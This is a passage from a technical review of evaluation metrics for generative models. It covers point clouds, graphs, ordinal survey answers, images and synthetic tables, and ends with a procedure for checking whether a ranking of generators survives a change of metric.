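| l-GAN, trained on Chamfer | 1.55 | 6.25 | 38.6% | 63.1% | 88.1% |
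| l-GAN, trained on earth mover's | 1.48 | 5.43 | 39.2% | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| PC-GAN | 1.12 | 5.83 | 23.6% | 92.2% | 90.9% |
| PointFlow | 0.91 | 5.22 | 44.0% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| Real training shapes | 1.03 | 5.33 | 48.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

With the Chamfer distance used throughout, matching distance and test accuracy rank five of the six pairs among the four GANs in opposite orders. r-GAN is second of the four on matching distance, although the test identifies its output almost every time. Its coverage is 15%, so it may be making a narrow range of average-shaped cars. Each real car would then have one of them fairly near, much as the average face was fairly near every real face.

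Test accuracy also needs to be compared with the score of real data. Real training airplanes scored 71% with Chamfer distance and 68% with earth mover's distance. With about 400 shapes in each set, these scores are too far from 50% to be due to chance. The training and reference airplanes evidently differ, so 50% is not a realistic target. PointFlow's 76% with Chamfer distance is poor compared with 50%, but only five points worse than real data.

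Later papers mostly added the new score to the old ones. *FPSGen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, still reports shape coverage and minimum matching distance alongside it.

### Changing the base distance

The two versions of l-GAN in the car table are both GANs that work on encoded shapes, but one learned its encoding with the Chamfer distance and the other with earth mover's distance. For airplanes, chairs and cars, each version does better on test accuracy under the distance used in its own training. Under Chamfer, the Chamfer version leads by only 1.4 points on airplanes, 0.3 on chairs and 6.7 on cars. Under earth mover's distance, the earth mover's version leads by 11.6, 19.7 and 19.8 points. The earth mover's version is probably the better choice for someone with no reason to prefer either distance, because it loses little under Chamfer and gains a lot under earth mover's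 distance. PointFlow used neither distance in training and came first under both.

He and colleagues found a similar reversal for street scenes of 180,000 points. In one of their tests, a separate model generated a sparse laser scan and each method filled it in. Distillation-DPO, an earlier method, had a better matching distance than FPSGen under Chamfer (7.9 against 8.7) but a much worse one under earth mover's distance (13.2 against 6.4). FPSGen had higher shape coverage under both, with 28% against 24% for Chamfer and 31% against 2% for earth mover's distance.

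The likely cause is the density of the points. Distillation-DPO starts from copies of the partial scan, which has few points in distant or hidden areas, and He and colleagues argue that the completed scenes inherit this sparseness. Chamfer distance hardly penalises an area for having too few points, as long as it has some. That may be acceptable for locating obstacles, but a scene meant to stand in for a dense, complete scan also needs the right density.

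### Noise, position and the spacing of points

Bastico, Ryckelynck and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation*, tested the scores on real shapes that they altered by adding noise or moving the shapes slightly. They treated 4,573 training shapes as the output of an ideal generator and compared them with 753 reference shapes.

With the Chamfer distance, low to medium noise could improve the minimum matching distance. One plausible reason is that Chamfer matches each real point to the nearest generated point. If a real and a generated surface run parallel at a distance a, and noise of standard deviation σ is added at right angles to the generated one, the average squared distance from a generated point to the real surface rises from a² to a² + σ². But each real point has several generated points nearby, and the noise moves some of them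 closer to it. If the closest has moved by cσ, the squared distance from the real point falls to about a² − 2acσ. For small σ, this decrease is larger than the σ² increase. The earth mover's distance has to use every point once, so it can't be based only on the points that moved closer, and it rose steadily with noise in the tests.

Bastico and colleagues also found that shifting a shape slightly could make a different reference shape its nearest. This changed shape coverage and test accuracy even though the shape itself was the same. Moving both shapes to a common centre before measuring the distance fixes this.

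They also recommend replacing Chamfer with an existing variant, the density-aware Chamfer distance. If the nearest neighbour of a point x is ŷ, and n points in total have ŷ as their nearest neighbour, x contributes

1 − (1/n) · exp(−α ‖x − ŷ‖),

where α sets how quickly the credit fades with distance. The distance averages these contributions in both directions. In the example with the chair, many seat points would share the same neighbours and each would get only a fraction of the credit, so the crowded seat would cost something.

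Bastico and colleagues scored the same generated shapes against two sets of reference clouds of the same objects, one with evenly spaced points and one with randomly drawn points. They centred the shapes both times. The generators' rankings changed between the two sets, which means the scores depend on how the reference points were sampled as well as on shape.

| Generator and category | Base distance | Test accuracy, even spacing | Test accuracy, random points |
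|---|---|---|---|
| LDT, airplanes | Density-aware Chamfer | 90.3% (last of 9) | 54.2% (first) |
| LDT, cars | Density-aware Chamfer | 75.9% (last of 8) | 52.6% (first) |
| DiPT, airplanes | Earth mover's | 74.3% (first) | 87.2% (8th of 9) |
| DiPT, cars | Earth mover's | 60.3% (first) | 73.4% (last of 8) |

Averaged over chairs, airplanes and cars, the rank correlation between the two rankings by test accuracy was −0.11 with the density-aware distance and 0.39 with earth mover's distance. For shape coverage, the correlation was 0.75 with both distances. For minimum matching distance, it was 0.96 with the density-aware distance but only 0.30 with earth mover's distance. Test accuracy, which the field adopted for its reliability, was therefore the least stable of the three scores with the density-aware distance.

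The results differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. With the density-aware distance, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.8 for chairs and about −0.8 for cars. Some of the changes in the ranking for cars must be due to chance, because six of the eight generators scored between 50.6% and 53.4% against the evenly spaced references. But some scores changed by 20 or 30 points, which chance can't explain.

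Bastico and colleagues trained DiPT, the generator they propose, on evenly spaced points. If its output is also evenly spaced, that would explain its fall under earth mover's distance. Compared with randomly sampled references, its airplanes would share a spacing pattern with one another but not with the real ones, so a generated airplane's nearest neighbour would more likely be another generated airplane. The test would then detect differences in how the surfaces were sampled as well as any difference in shape.

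To judge surfaces more directly, Bastico and colleagues introduced surface normal concordance. It finds the closest reference shape for each generated one and compares the directions the two surfaces face at neighbouring points. Its rankings were very stable, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.92, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Like fidelity distance, surface normal concordance can give a good score to a generator that repeats one smooth chair.

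### Graphs and the kernel discrepancy

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. People can't easily judge by eye whether two large graphs are alike, and computing the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other is too slow. Evaluators therefore usually summarise each graph as a histogram of some statistic and compare the histograms with a kernel discrepancy. For real histograms x and generated ones y, its square is

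average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where the kernel k gives the similarity of two histograms. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), with bandwidth σ.

The evaluator has to choose a statistic, a kernel and a bandwidth. The statistic can be a histogram of node degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges. It can also be the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves connected, or the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix, which depend on how the whole graph is connected. Each statistic discards some information about the graph, and no kernel can recover it. For example, every node has a clustering coefficient of 1 both in a single fully connected graph and in a graph made of several separate clusters that are each fully connected.

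The bandwidth determines which of the remaining differences count. If σ is very small, each graph resembles only itself, and the usual unbiased estimate, which leaves out self-comparisons, is close to zero for every generator. If σ is very large, the squared discrepancy is approximately

‖mean of x − mean of y‖² / σ²,

so only the averages matter.

A small example shows how the choice of bandwidth, σ, can change a ranking. In this example, each graph is described by one number, its average degree. Half of the real graphs have an average degree of 3 and half have 5. One generator always produces graphs with an average degree of 4. The other produces half at 3.5 and half at 5.5. With σ = 0.5, the squared discrepancies are 1.23 for the first generator and 0.39 for the second, so the second ranks higher. With σ = 5, they are 0.0012 and 0.0089, so the first ranks higher, although it never produces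 a graph of either real type. This happens because the score at that bandwidth depends mostly on the mean, and the first generator's mean matches that of the real graphs exactly.

O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, showed that this happens with trained models. They ran three generators, GraphRNN, GRAN and Graph Score Matching, on four collections of artificial graphs. The original papers on these models had each used a different kernel, with bandwidths fixed in advance without explanation. O'Bray and colleagues tried all three kernels with bandwidths from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. They labelled the models A, B and C without saying which was which, because they were criticising the evaluation.

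On graphs with a community structure, switching kernels while keeping the degree histogram and bandwidth fixed changed which model came first. With clustering coefficients on the same graphs, model B came first at the bandwidths where the discrepancy separated the models most clearly, but model A came first at the bandwidth from the original papers, where the curves were nearly flat. On another collection of graphs, O'Bray and colleagues varied both the bandwidth and the number of histogram bins. Each of the three models came first for some combination, so a developer who tried enough settings could have reported any of them as the best.

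One of the three kernels was not even valid. It replaced the Euclidean distance in the Gaussian formula with the total variation distance between histograms, and the result can give a negative squared discrepancy. Suppose that in half of the real graphs the nodes are split evenly between degrees 2 and 3, and in the other half between degrees 1 and 4. A generator instead pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. With σ = 1, the squared discrepancy is

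1 + exp(−1/2) − 2 exp(−1/8) ≈ −0.16.

The wrong generator therefore scores better than an exact copy of the real graphs, which would score 0. Removing the square from the distance in the exponent makes the kernel valid again.

### What O'Bray and colleagues recommend

The first remedy is to report the discrepancy between the training and test graphs alongside the models' scores. A reader can't tell whether the difference between 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ and 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ matters without knowing how two sets of real graphs would score against each other.

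The second is to use a valid, fast kernel. O'Bray and colleagues suggest the Gaussian, the Laplacian or the linear kernel. For 1,000 graphs, the kernel based on earth mover's distance took 27 minutes, the Gaussian 21 seconds and the linear 6 seconds. The linear kernel has no bandwidth to choose, but it compares only the average histograms. In the example with the invalid kernel, both sets have the same average histogram, with a quarter of the nodes at each degree, so the linear kernel gives exactly 0. The ordinary Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives 0.05, which correctly shows a difference.

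For the remaining choices, they propose a test that doesn't involve the competing models. The evaluator takes the real graphs, randomly adds, removes or rewires more and more edges, and picks the kernel and bandwidth whose discrepancy correlates best with the amount of damage. In their experiments, the correlations ranged from strong under the best settings to absent or negative under the worst. Choosing the settings this way stops a developer from picking a bandwidth because it favours a particular model. It doesn't guarantee the right ranking, because the errors of trained generators are more systematic than random edge changes, and a bandwidth that works well for one kind of damage may work poorly for another.

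The practice that O'Bray and colleagues criticised was still common four years later. *Beyond MMD* (Romano, Grassia and Mangioni, 2025) reports that evaluations of graph generators typically rely on kernel discrepancy, and proposes a trained graph classifier as a replacement. This description doesn't show how many recent papers add a train–test baseline or choose the bandwidth with a perturbation test.

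The choice of metric hardly matters when one generator is much better than the others. In *GRAN is superior to GraphRNN*, Touat, Stier and colleagues (2023) compared GRAN with two versions of GraphRNN on grid-shaped graphs. They encoded the graphs with a network trained to recognise types of graph, and scored them with the Fréchet distance and with two combined scores, one for Precision and Recall and one for Density and Coverage. GRAN came first on all three. Changing the graphs used to train the encoder moved GRAN's Fréchet distance from 737 to about 41,000, but GRAN still came first every time. On the combined Precision and Recall score, it got at least 0.84, while neither version of GraphRNN exceeded 0.05.

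### Survey answers on an ordered scale

Some researchers use language models to imitate how a population would answer a survey. They then need to check whether the model's answers are distributed over the options as people's are. With only five options, this comparison needs no encoder, and sampling error is small. But the evaluator still has to decide whether "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree".

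Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

a sum with a separate term for each option, so shuffling the options leaves it unchanged. Wasserstein-1 distance uses the order, since it adds up the gaps between the cumulative shares. Neighbouring options count as one step apart here.

The metrics disagree in the following example. The columns run from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5), and the divergence is in nats.

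| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Wasserstein-1 | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | | |
| First model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| Second model | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.014 |

The first model turns every "agree" into "strongly agree", which moves 20% of the answers by one step. The second moves 10% of the answers by four steps, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first model's Wasserstein distance is therefore half the second's. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence is six times the second's, partly because this metric heavily penalises the first model for leaving an option empty.

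The Wasserstein ranking suits an analyst who tracks average opinion, because the average answer is 3.0 for people, 3.2 for the first model and 3.4 for the second. The second model is better for reporting how many people strongly agree, since it is off by 10 percentage points and the first model by 20. If the options have no order, as with a choice between political parties, numbering them to compute a Wasserstein distance makes no sense.

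The Wasserstein result also depends on all steps being equally large. If the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" has length g and the others have length 1, the first model's distance is 0.2g and the second's is 0.1(3 + g), so the first model's is smaller as long as g is below 3. With equal steps of length 1 on a five-point scale, any model's distance is between one and four times its share of misplaced answers, so a model that misplaces more than four times as many answers as another always has the larger Wasserstein distance.

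*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on a related task, summarising reviews to answer questions such as what guests think of a hotel's breakfast. The system selects 20 reviews and passes them to a language model, which writes the summary. To keep minority views from disappearing, the selection should have the same spread of opinion as all the reviews on that topic. Each review has a value from −30 to +30, in steps of 10. The program adds one review at a time, always the one that brings the selection closest to the full set's spread. Thakur and colleagues ran it once with Wasserstein distance and once with Jensen–Shannon divergence, and changed nothing else.

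The paper scored both selections by Wasserstein distance. For hotels, the Wasserstein version had an error of 2.76 and the Jensen–Shannon version 3.00. For cars, the errors were 4.14 and 4.54. The Wasserstein version's error was therefore 8.0% lower for hotels and 8.8% lower for cars; the paper reports 8.7% and 9.7% because it divides by the smaller value. On a forum for online sellers, the two versions were nearly tied at 8.84 and 8.87.

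The advantage is small, even though a method that minimises Wasserstein distance should do well when it is scored by that distance. The differences for hotels and cars are less than a twentieth of one step on the scale. Ordinary search results had errors of 13.60 and 13.33, so using either measure to select reviews gave most of the improvement. A language model that judged the written summaries also favoured the Wasserstein version, by 7 percentage points, which gives it some independent support. But the study compares ways of selecting reviews, so it can't show how often the two measures would rank language models differently.

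The order was reversed in a second pair of methods, which weigh the match with the target against each review's relevance. The Jensen–Shannon version had the lower Wasserstein error, at 2.51 against 4.02 for hotels and 3.32 against 3.41 for cars. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to its selecting nearly twice as many reviews about the right topic.

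## Checking the metrics against human judgement, known likelihoods and practical use

When two metrics disagree, scoring more models with them can't show which one to trust, so the metrics have to be checked against an outside standard. Researchers have tried three: whether people mistake generated images for photographs, how far a generator's probabilities are from known true ones, and how well a program trained on generated data works on real data.

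### Asking people whether an image is real

Stein and colleagues tested 41 generators trained on four image collections: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) and LSUN-Bedroom. They recruited 1,036 people, at least 25 for each generator. Each participant saw one image at a time, either a training photograph or a generated image, and chose "real" or "fake". Participants judged 40 practice images and then 200 scored images, half of them generated, and learned the right answer after every choice. A generator's score is the share of wrong answers. The best possible score is 50%, which means people are only guessing.

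Images from diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they tied with images from GANs and transformer-based models. FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models. Except on CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human error and any common metric computed from Inception features.

FID also depends on diversity, so the diffusion models might have scored worse because their images were less varied. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. Lack of variety did not explain the disagreement. GigaGAN, for example, matched the variety of the training images much less closely than most diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. The researchers also found that people do not reject unusual but genuine photographs, a bias that would have put varied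 generators at a disadvantage.

The remaining explanation was the encoder, Inception-v3, which had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Maps of the image regions that most influenced FID showed the effect of this training. The regions usually lay outside the face in images of faces and covered a single object in images of bedrooms. With DINOv2, they covered the main objects and the overall structure of the scene. Once the encoder was fixed, the Fréchet distance, its version extrapolated to unlimited samples and kernel discrepancy gave nearly the same ranking, so the choice among them mattered much less than the choice of encoder. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 in all image metrics. In 2026, *GPIC* cited the better match with human judgement as one reason for making FD-DINOv2 its main score.

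### The same ratings, re-analysed

In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) compared these ratings with a range of metrics, separately for each collection. The table shows some of the metrics' correlations with human error. The signs are reversed for distances, so that 1 always means perfect agreement with people.

| Metric and encoder | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
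|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, Inception-v3 (FID) | 0.96 | −0.37 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Kernel discrepancy, DINOv2 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Kernel discrepancy, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Coverage, DINOv2 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Recall, DINOv2 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Precision, DINOv2 | −0.71 | 0.74 | 0.49 | −0.08 |
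| Density, DINOv2 | −0.86 | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.15 |

The evidence for preferring DINOv2 to Inception comes from ImageNet and bedroom images. Both encoders work on CIFAR-10, and DINOv2 shows no advantage on faces. *GICDM* (2026) corrects distance-based scores for points that are near neighbours of unusually many others. It also reports no significant correlations with human error on faces, and almost none on any dataset with Inception features. Its correction maintained or improved agreement with human judgement for Clipped Density and symmetric Precision, but often worsened it for scores that are more sensitive to outliers among the real images.

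Coverage, a diversity score, matches people's judgement of realism better than Precision and Density, which are meant to measure fidelity. Unrealistic images are rarely close enough to real ones to raise Coverage, which helps explain this result. The negative values on CIFAR-10 are probably due in part to RESFLOW, which Salvy and colleagues found to have an inflated Density. RESFLOW is a normalizing flow, the type of model that fooled people least often on that dataset.

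These correlations are rough because each collection has at most 13 generators. With the 11 on ImageNet, a measured correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.3 and 0.9. The analysis by Ristori and colleagues isn't an independent replication either, since it uses only the 2023 human ratings. Those ratings don't cover the one-step models in the 2026 ImageNet rankings.

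Ristori and colleagues propose a score that doesn't use a pretrained encoder. They train a separate classifier for each generator to tell its images from real ones, and combine the classifier's accuracy with a measure of how strongly individual pixels affect its decisions. The score's correlations with human error on the four collections, with the sign reversed again, were 0.77, 0.69, 0.96 and 0.90. It was the only score with a significant correlation on all four, although FD-DINOv2 correlated more strongly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

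### What single-image ratings leave out

Suppose a generator produces flawless photographs, but only of half the types in the data. No single generated image would show that the other types are missing. A participant who knew both distributions could still tell real images from generated ones better than chance, because every image of a missing type must be real. The lowest possible error rate is (1 − total variation distance)/2, which is 25% here. But nobody who sees 100 generated images from a collection with 1,000 classes can work out which types never appear. Stein and colleagues say they designed the experiment to measure realism, not diversity.

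Stein and colleagues sampled the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 at guidance strengths of 1.5 and 4. Images made with the stronger guidance fooled people more often but varied less within each class. FD-DINOv2 gave the weaker guidance a better score. This disagreement with people counts in the metric's favour, because a metric that followed the human ratings perfectly would have ignored the lost variety. The strongly guided model still had a very good score, though, and Stein and colleagues conclude that FD-DINOv2 gives more weight to fidelity than to diversity.

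Human ratings therefore support the Fréchet distance, kernel discrepancy and Coverage if the features come from a suitable encoder. The study's 17 metrics did not include fidelity distance or coverage distance, the pair that Vashist and colleagues prefer to FD-DINOv2, so it does not show how well those two match human ratings.

### A reference distribution with known probabilities

The second standard needs data whose true distribution is known, which rules out photographs. Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, made their own. They drew 100,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels from Image-GPT, a model that gives an exact probability for every image, and treated them as the real data. On 70,000 of these they trained several sizes of two kinds of likelihood model, PixelSnail and VD-VAE, and saved a copy of each every five passes through the data.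 They then estimated two divergences for every copy:

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p log( p(x) / q(x) ),  KL(q ‖ p) = E_q log( q(x) / p(x) ),

where p is Image-GPT and q the trained generator. The first is large if the generator gives little probability to images that the data contain. The second, the reverse divergence, is large if the generator produces images that the data would almost never contain. It requires p, so nobody can compute it exactly for real photographs. The 99% noise in Theis and colleagues' example barely affects the first divergence, but it would make the reverse one enormous, because Image-GPT gives noise almost no probability.

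Betzalel and colleagues report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. If there are no ties, two measures with a correlation of τ rank (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the same order, which gives the following shares.

| Metric, all with Inception-v3 | Pairs in the same order as KL | Pairs in the same order as reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| FID, extrapolated to unlimited samples | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| FID with standardised image resizing | 89.5% | 86.0% |
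| Kernel discrepancy | 88.9% | 85.5% |
| FID | 85.1% | 81.7% |
| Inception Score | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The older Inception Score, which rewards confident class predictions spread over many classes, did worst, and Betzalel and colleagues recommend dropping it. Ordinary FID contradicted the KL divergence on about 15% of model pairs, mainly those with similar models. After 15 to 20 passes through the data, both divergences changed slowly while FID kept fluctuating. Only large differences in FID were informative in this test. Removing the sampling bias by extrapolation, as Chong and Forsyth proposed, cut the share of contradicted pairs to under 10%.

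The two divergences penalise opposite faults, yet they ordered 94% of pairs the same way. This suggests that in most pairs one generator was better in both fidelity and diversity. Such pairs are easy for a metric to order, and the test had hardly any difficult ones, such as a generator that misses modes against one that blurs them. It also had no GANs, because they provide no likelihood, and for VD-VAE the researchers had only a bound on it. They didn't include nearest-neighbour distances or Coverage either. So the test supports the Fréchet and kernel family over the Inception Score, but it can't show whether that family is better than the other metrics.

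Betzalel and colleagues also recommended replacing Inception-v3 with CLIP, partly because CLIP features came much closer to passing a test for Gaussian shape, which the Fréchet formula assumes. But features that fit this assumption better can still miss what people notice. In a later human study, Stein and colleagues found that the small version of CLIP that Betzalel's group had used matched human ratings poorly, while a larger version did much better.

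### Training a classifier on generated images

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) trained a standard classifier on generated images instead of the ImageNet training set, then measured its accuracy on real photographs. If a generator has learned the distribution, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on real data.

The models are long out of date, but the results are still one of the clearest examples of models with a good FID being of little practical use. All the images below are 256 by 256 pixels. Truncation keeps a GAN's random input near its centre, so lower truncation values give cleaner but less varied images.

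| Training images | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| Real photographs, compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 69.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.8% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 20.75 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.42 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 28.67 | 41.0% |

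BigGAN-deep has a better FID than VQ-VAE-2 at every truncation in the table, but classifiers trained on its images are less accurate. At 128 by 128 pixels, a model that builds images piece by piece had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep (46.05 against 4.22) but a higher classifier accuracy (54% against 41%). For BigGAN-deep itself, a truncation of 0.2 gives a better FID than one of 2.0, but the classifier trained on images generated at 2.0 is eight times as accurate.

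Part of the explanation seems to be that FID gives heavy weight to slight changes that matter little to the classifier. In the second row, photographs that VQ-VAE-2 has compressed and restored look nearly identical to the originals and are almost as useful for training, but their FID is worse than BigGAN-deep's best. BigGAN-deep has a more serious fault, which is that its images vary too little within classes. For four classes, including hot-air balloons and spatulas, the classifier trained on its images didn't recognise a single real photograph.

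When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, the order changed, and BigGAN-deep did better than VQ-VAE-2. Only BigGAN-deep's low-truncation images helped, raising top-5 accuracy (the right class among the first five guesses) by about 0.2 percentage points, although they were nearly useless on their own. The real photographs already supply the variety, so clean images help more. Usefulness therefore involves at least two criteria. Replacing real data calls for a metric that penalises missing variety, such as coverage distance or Coverage, though Ravuri and Vinyals didn't compute either. Fidelity matters more when adding to real data.

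Classification accuracy misses some flaws in generators. A generator that copies its training set gets the same accuracy as real data. In principle, so does one that mixes perfect images with noise unlike any photograph, because the classifier is never tested on such noise. Likelihood-based models also don't always score higher than GANs. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN reached 72% and PixelCNN, a likelihood model, 64%.

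Diffusion models have since closed most of the gap. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports 69.24% accuracy for a classifier trained only on images generated at a higher resolution by a fine-tuned version of the text-to-image model Imagen. It also calls this accuracy a better guide than FID to how useful generated data is for training.

### Synthetic tables

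Synthetic tables often serve to train prediction models, so practical use is a natural standard for them. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Fatras and Kachman (2023), in *Generating and Imputing Tabular Data via Diffusion and Flow-based Gradient-Boosted Trees*, compared eight generators on 27 data sets. They measured Wasserstein distance and Coverage against held-out real rows. Then they trained four ordinary prediction methods on the generated rows and tested them on real ones. For numerical outcomes the score is R², the share of variance explained, and for categories it is F1, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. Forest-Flow and Forest-VP are their own methods. These are the average scores:

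| Generator | Wasserstein (lower is better) | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training rows | 1.81 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Forest-Flow | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Forest-VP | 1.94 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| TVAE | 2.35 | 0.63 | −0.47 | 0.52 |
| CTAB-GAN+ | 2.89 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian copula | 2.99 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| STaSy | 3.66 | 0.63 | −4.21 | 0.61 |
| CTGAN | 3.74 | 0.28 | −0.43 | 0.35 |
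| TabDDPM | 4.79 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

TabDDPM, a diffusion model, has the worst Wasserstein distance of the eight generators and the best R². The two scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different data sets. R² exists only for those with a numerical outcome, at most seven of the 27, while the Wasserstein score covers every set with fewer than 5,000 training rows. A few very bad results also dominate TabDDPM's average Wasserstein distance. When Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues ranked the generators on each data set and averaged the ranks, TabDDPM came third on Wasserstein distance instead of last. It still came first on R², ahead of Forest-Flow, which led on both Wasserstein distance and Coverage.

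*Scaling Up Diffusion and Flow-based XGBoost Models* (Cresswell and Kim, 2024) repeated the comparison with 12 generators, including larger versions of the Forest methods. A different generator had the best average rank on each of three criteria. One enlarged version of Forest-Flow led on Wasserstein distance to held-out rows (1.9), and another led on F1 (3.1). TabDDPM again led on R² (2.0), just ahead of the second Forest-Flow version (2.1), but its average rank on Wasserstein distance was 6.4.

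The metrics agree much better on the lower-ranked generators. In the average ranks that Cresswell and Kim published for the 12 generators, Wasserstein distance has a rank correlation of 0.94 with F1 and 0.78 with R². For Coverage, the correlations are 0.91 and 0.87. These figures probably overstate the agreement to expect among unrelated generators, because half of the 12 are variants of the Forest methods, which do well on most metrics. Neither metric family has a clear advantage here, since both identify the poor generators but don't reliably identify the most useful of the good ones.

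A constructed example shows why Wasserstein distance can rank the wrong generator first on tables. Both studies add up the differences over all columns, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the example, a table has ten independent inputs spread evenly over that range and an outcome that always equals the first input. One generator shifts every input by 0.05 and leaves the outcome alone, so its Wasserstein distance is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Another reproduces the inputs perfectly but shuffles the outcomes among the rows. Its distance is at most 1/3, the average gap between two random outcomes, so it ranks first. Yet a linear model trained on the shifted table reaches an R² of 0.97 on real rows, while one trained on the shuffled table gets about 0. Prediction depends only on the relation between inputs and outcome, which contributes little to a distance that treats every column alike. Someone who already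 knows which outcome the table will be used to predict can train the prediction model and test it directly, which takes little computing for most tables.

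## How to test whether a ranking survives a change of metric

Developers often can't test generators directly on their intended use, because the tests take too many resources or the uses aren't yet known. They then have to rank the generators by indirect scores, and other reasonable scores might give a different order. The procedure below checks for this. It is unnecessary when direct testing is feasible because, as Räisä and colleagues note, a proxy isn't needed for something that can be computed.

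### Decisions to make before scoring

The first step is to name the fault that would do the most harm and choose a metric that responds to it. For missing types, that could be coverage distance or Coverage. For wrong averages, it could be Wasserstein distance, and for bad individual samples, fidelity distance. If nobody knows in advance which fault to expect, the test should include metrics for at least two different faults.

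Evaluators should record their choice of metric before scoring any model, along with the exact encoder, the value of k or the bandwidth, the number of samples and the smallest gap that will count as a difference. Otherwise they can too easily find a setting that favours one model. O'Bray and colleagues showed that each of three graph generators could be made to rank first by changing the settings. If two generators are equally good and each setting ranks them like an independent coin toss, a developer who tries five settings has a 97% chance of finding at least one that favours their own model. Real settings are correlated, which lowers the chance, but a developer can also try far more than five. If the intended use doesn't dictate a value, evaluators should use the field's default, which leaves them nothing to adjust.

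Give every generator the same number of samples, the same reference set and the same encoder. Numbers copied from different papers often break this rule. Three image generators have an FID in the results of both Yang and colleagues, who drew 50,000 images from each, and Vashist and colleagues, who drew 100,000:

| Generator | FID, 50,000 images | FID, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 1.74 |
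| SiT-XL/2 + REPA | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 1.63 |

The differences of 0.34 to 0.39 are about what FID's sampling bias would produce. iMF-XL/2 scores 1.48 on 100,000 images, and REG, a multi-step model, scores 1.54 on 50,000. With 100,000 images, REG would probably score about 1.2 and rank first, whereas combining the two sets of results would put iMF-XL/2 ahead.

The size of the reference set can also affect the scores. Räisä and colleagues found that many fidelity and diversity scores still changed with the size of the data set at around 10,000 items. They point out that routine decisions, such as how to handle rows with missing values, change that size. Evaluators should make these decisions once and apply them to every generator.

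### A scale for the gaps

The next step is to score a set of real data as if a generator had produced it. This baseline set should be as large as the generated sets and should not overlap with the reference set. Ideally, neither set contains anything the generators trained on. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026), an article on generators in physics, assumes a held-out reference set throughout.

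The baseline shows how much of a score comes from finite sampling alone. The coverage distances of Priming-L and 250-step DiT-XL/2 are 29.89 and 29.74, a gap of 0.5%. But 100,000 real photographs would score about 25, so the gap is larger, though still small, at about 3% of the difference between either model's score and the real-data score.

A baseline can also show that a metric no longer measures improvement reliably. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for 50,000 validation photographs and 1.01 for BAR-L, an image generator. BAR-L's Fréchet distance is also lower than the photographs' with ConvNeXt features, but with the other four encoders it is 3.3 to 6.6 times theirs. Among generators already below the photographs' baseline, a lower FID is weak evidence of better images.

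The tester should then repeat the scoring to see whether the order changes. Berthet and colleagues estimate the probability of a wrong order by drawing new samples 512 times and counting how often the metric fails to put all the sets in the known order. The right order of rival generators is unknown, but the tester can still count how often the measured order changes. Each repeat should compare new samples from both generators with the same random part of the reference set, so that an unusual draw of real data affects both scores. If the order flips in more than, say, 5% of repeats, the tester should treat the pair as a tie.

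With only a few repeats, a signal-to-noise ratio is more practical. Oberski and colleagues use one to test whether a metric detects added noise, and the same formula works for two generators:

signal-to-noise ratio = (average difference in score) / (standard deviation of the difference).

A ratio well below 2 means that the order could easily change with new samples.

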